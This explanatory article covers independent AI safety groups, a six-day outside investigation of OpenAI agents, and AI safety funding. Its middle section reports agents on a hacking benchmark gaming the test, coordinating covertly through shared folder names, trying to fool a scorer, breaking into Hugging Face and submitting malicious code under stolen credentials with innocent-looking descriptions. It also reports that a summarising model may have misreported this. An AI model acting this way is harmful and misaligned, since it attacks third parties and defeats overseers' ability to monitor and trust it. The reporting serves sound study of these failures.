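Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and METR found work that companies had less reason to do, or couldn't credibly do for themselves.

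Redwood became best known for research on control, which means precautions against misaligned models. Companies can also do this research, but an outside group has no product to protect when it shows that a precaution fails.

ARC began with theory, and one of its first problems involved an AI guarding a diamond in a room full of cameras. If the AI learns to tamper with the cameras, people will still see the diamond on their screens after a thief has taken it. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, and ARC wanted a way to train it to tell people what it knows, even when they can't check the answer. Another team at ARC, which later became METR, tested what AI models could do, including GPT-4 before its release in 2023.

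A company can test its own models, but others don't have to trust the results, and it usually can't examine its rivals' models. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour by AI agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Other outside groups grade the companies, partly on how much testing they allow. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with a variety of outside testers.

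Outside judgement matters more if companies have reasons to overlook problems. Mills reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that industry insiders told Axios the race between laboratories, companies and countries might be incompatible with safety.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, investigating what the agents had done.

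OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had got in. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the programs, and the agents assigned to those started looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software through the same internal store. One agent noticed that it could create folders there with names the others could see, so it asked for help in a folder name. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting messages this way. About 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files.

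The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject any improperly obtained flag. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so they could have submitted the flags and got full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer they imagined, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

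This distinction matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers more carefully might not have stopped these agents. The people who drew it had read the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't normally show to outsiders.

OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine and publish. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They had seven questions to answer, and how OpenAI had trained the agents to work together was out of scope. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't use for their own experiments. OpenAI said its researchers couldn't use it either.

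METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, 16 times the Long-Term Future Fund's median grant. The investigators needed it because they had about 1,300 very long records to read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model often accepted an agent's own account of what it was doing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them.

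OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from cuts they had marked. OpenAI commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. They admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

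Readers disagreed about how independent the investigation was. In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter pointed out that future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Another thought the report was far better than OpenAI's account alone would have been. OpenAI let the team return twice and gave it about 1,000 more records, which made the report much stronger, but no rule required OpenAI to do so.

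### Current funders

Donors have much more money for AI safety than they did a few years ago. The estimates below, compiled in mid-2026, are partly guesswork.

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
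| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Five smaller funds | $19m | at least $30m |

The 2025 column adds up to about $550 million, 72 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. The forecasts for 2026 come to nearly $1.8 billion, though Longview's figure is just double its total for the first half of the year. Some money may appear twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers only public grants from two of its funds, one of which deals with global catastrophic risks in general. These problems of definition also make it risky to compare the 2025 total with the $111 million estimated for 2024.

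The OpenAI Foundation would be an unusual funder of outside research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the nonprofit's 26 percent stake in OpenAI accounts for much of its roughly $130 billion in wealth. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). If its grantees found a serious problem with OpenAI's models, they could reduce the foundation's wealth.

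Governments now also fund some alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. In February 2026, it announced another £12 million and the project's first 60 grants. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also get computing power and advice from the institute's staff.

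OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the UK's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also supported the project. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the institute oversees how projects are selected and that OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice. This arrangement gives researchers more independence from a company than a direct grant would.

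It is less clear how long the money will last. In February the government promised a second round of grants for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but that it expected to offer other academic grants. The £27 million is roughly what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in an average month of 2025.

### Do companies spend more on safety than donors?

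Companies still don't publish full safety budgets. One estimate from about 2023 is that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent $32 million a year on safety, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The figure is the number of safety researchers multiplied by their average salary, then doubled to cover other costs.

Applying the same method to Olson's 373 people gives about $220 million if the average salary is $300,000, and about $410 million if everyone earns what OpenAI advertised for its senior safety job. Both figures are below the estimated $550 million that outside funders gave in 2025. But much of that money went to policy work, training and other activities besides technical research, and some of the companies' safety staff don't work on alignment.

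The estimate for companies also understates spending on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own figure for a single week. If a company spent, for example, $5 billion a year on computing for research, 6 percent would be $300 million, more than the lower estimate for all the safety staff at four companies. Nobody knows whether that week was typical or whether other companies use a similar share, so total company spending on safety could be a few hundred million dollars a year or well over a billion. The available figures don't show whether companies or donors spend more.
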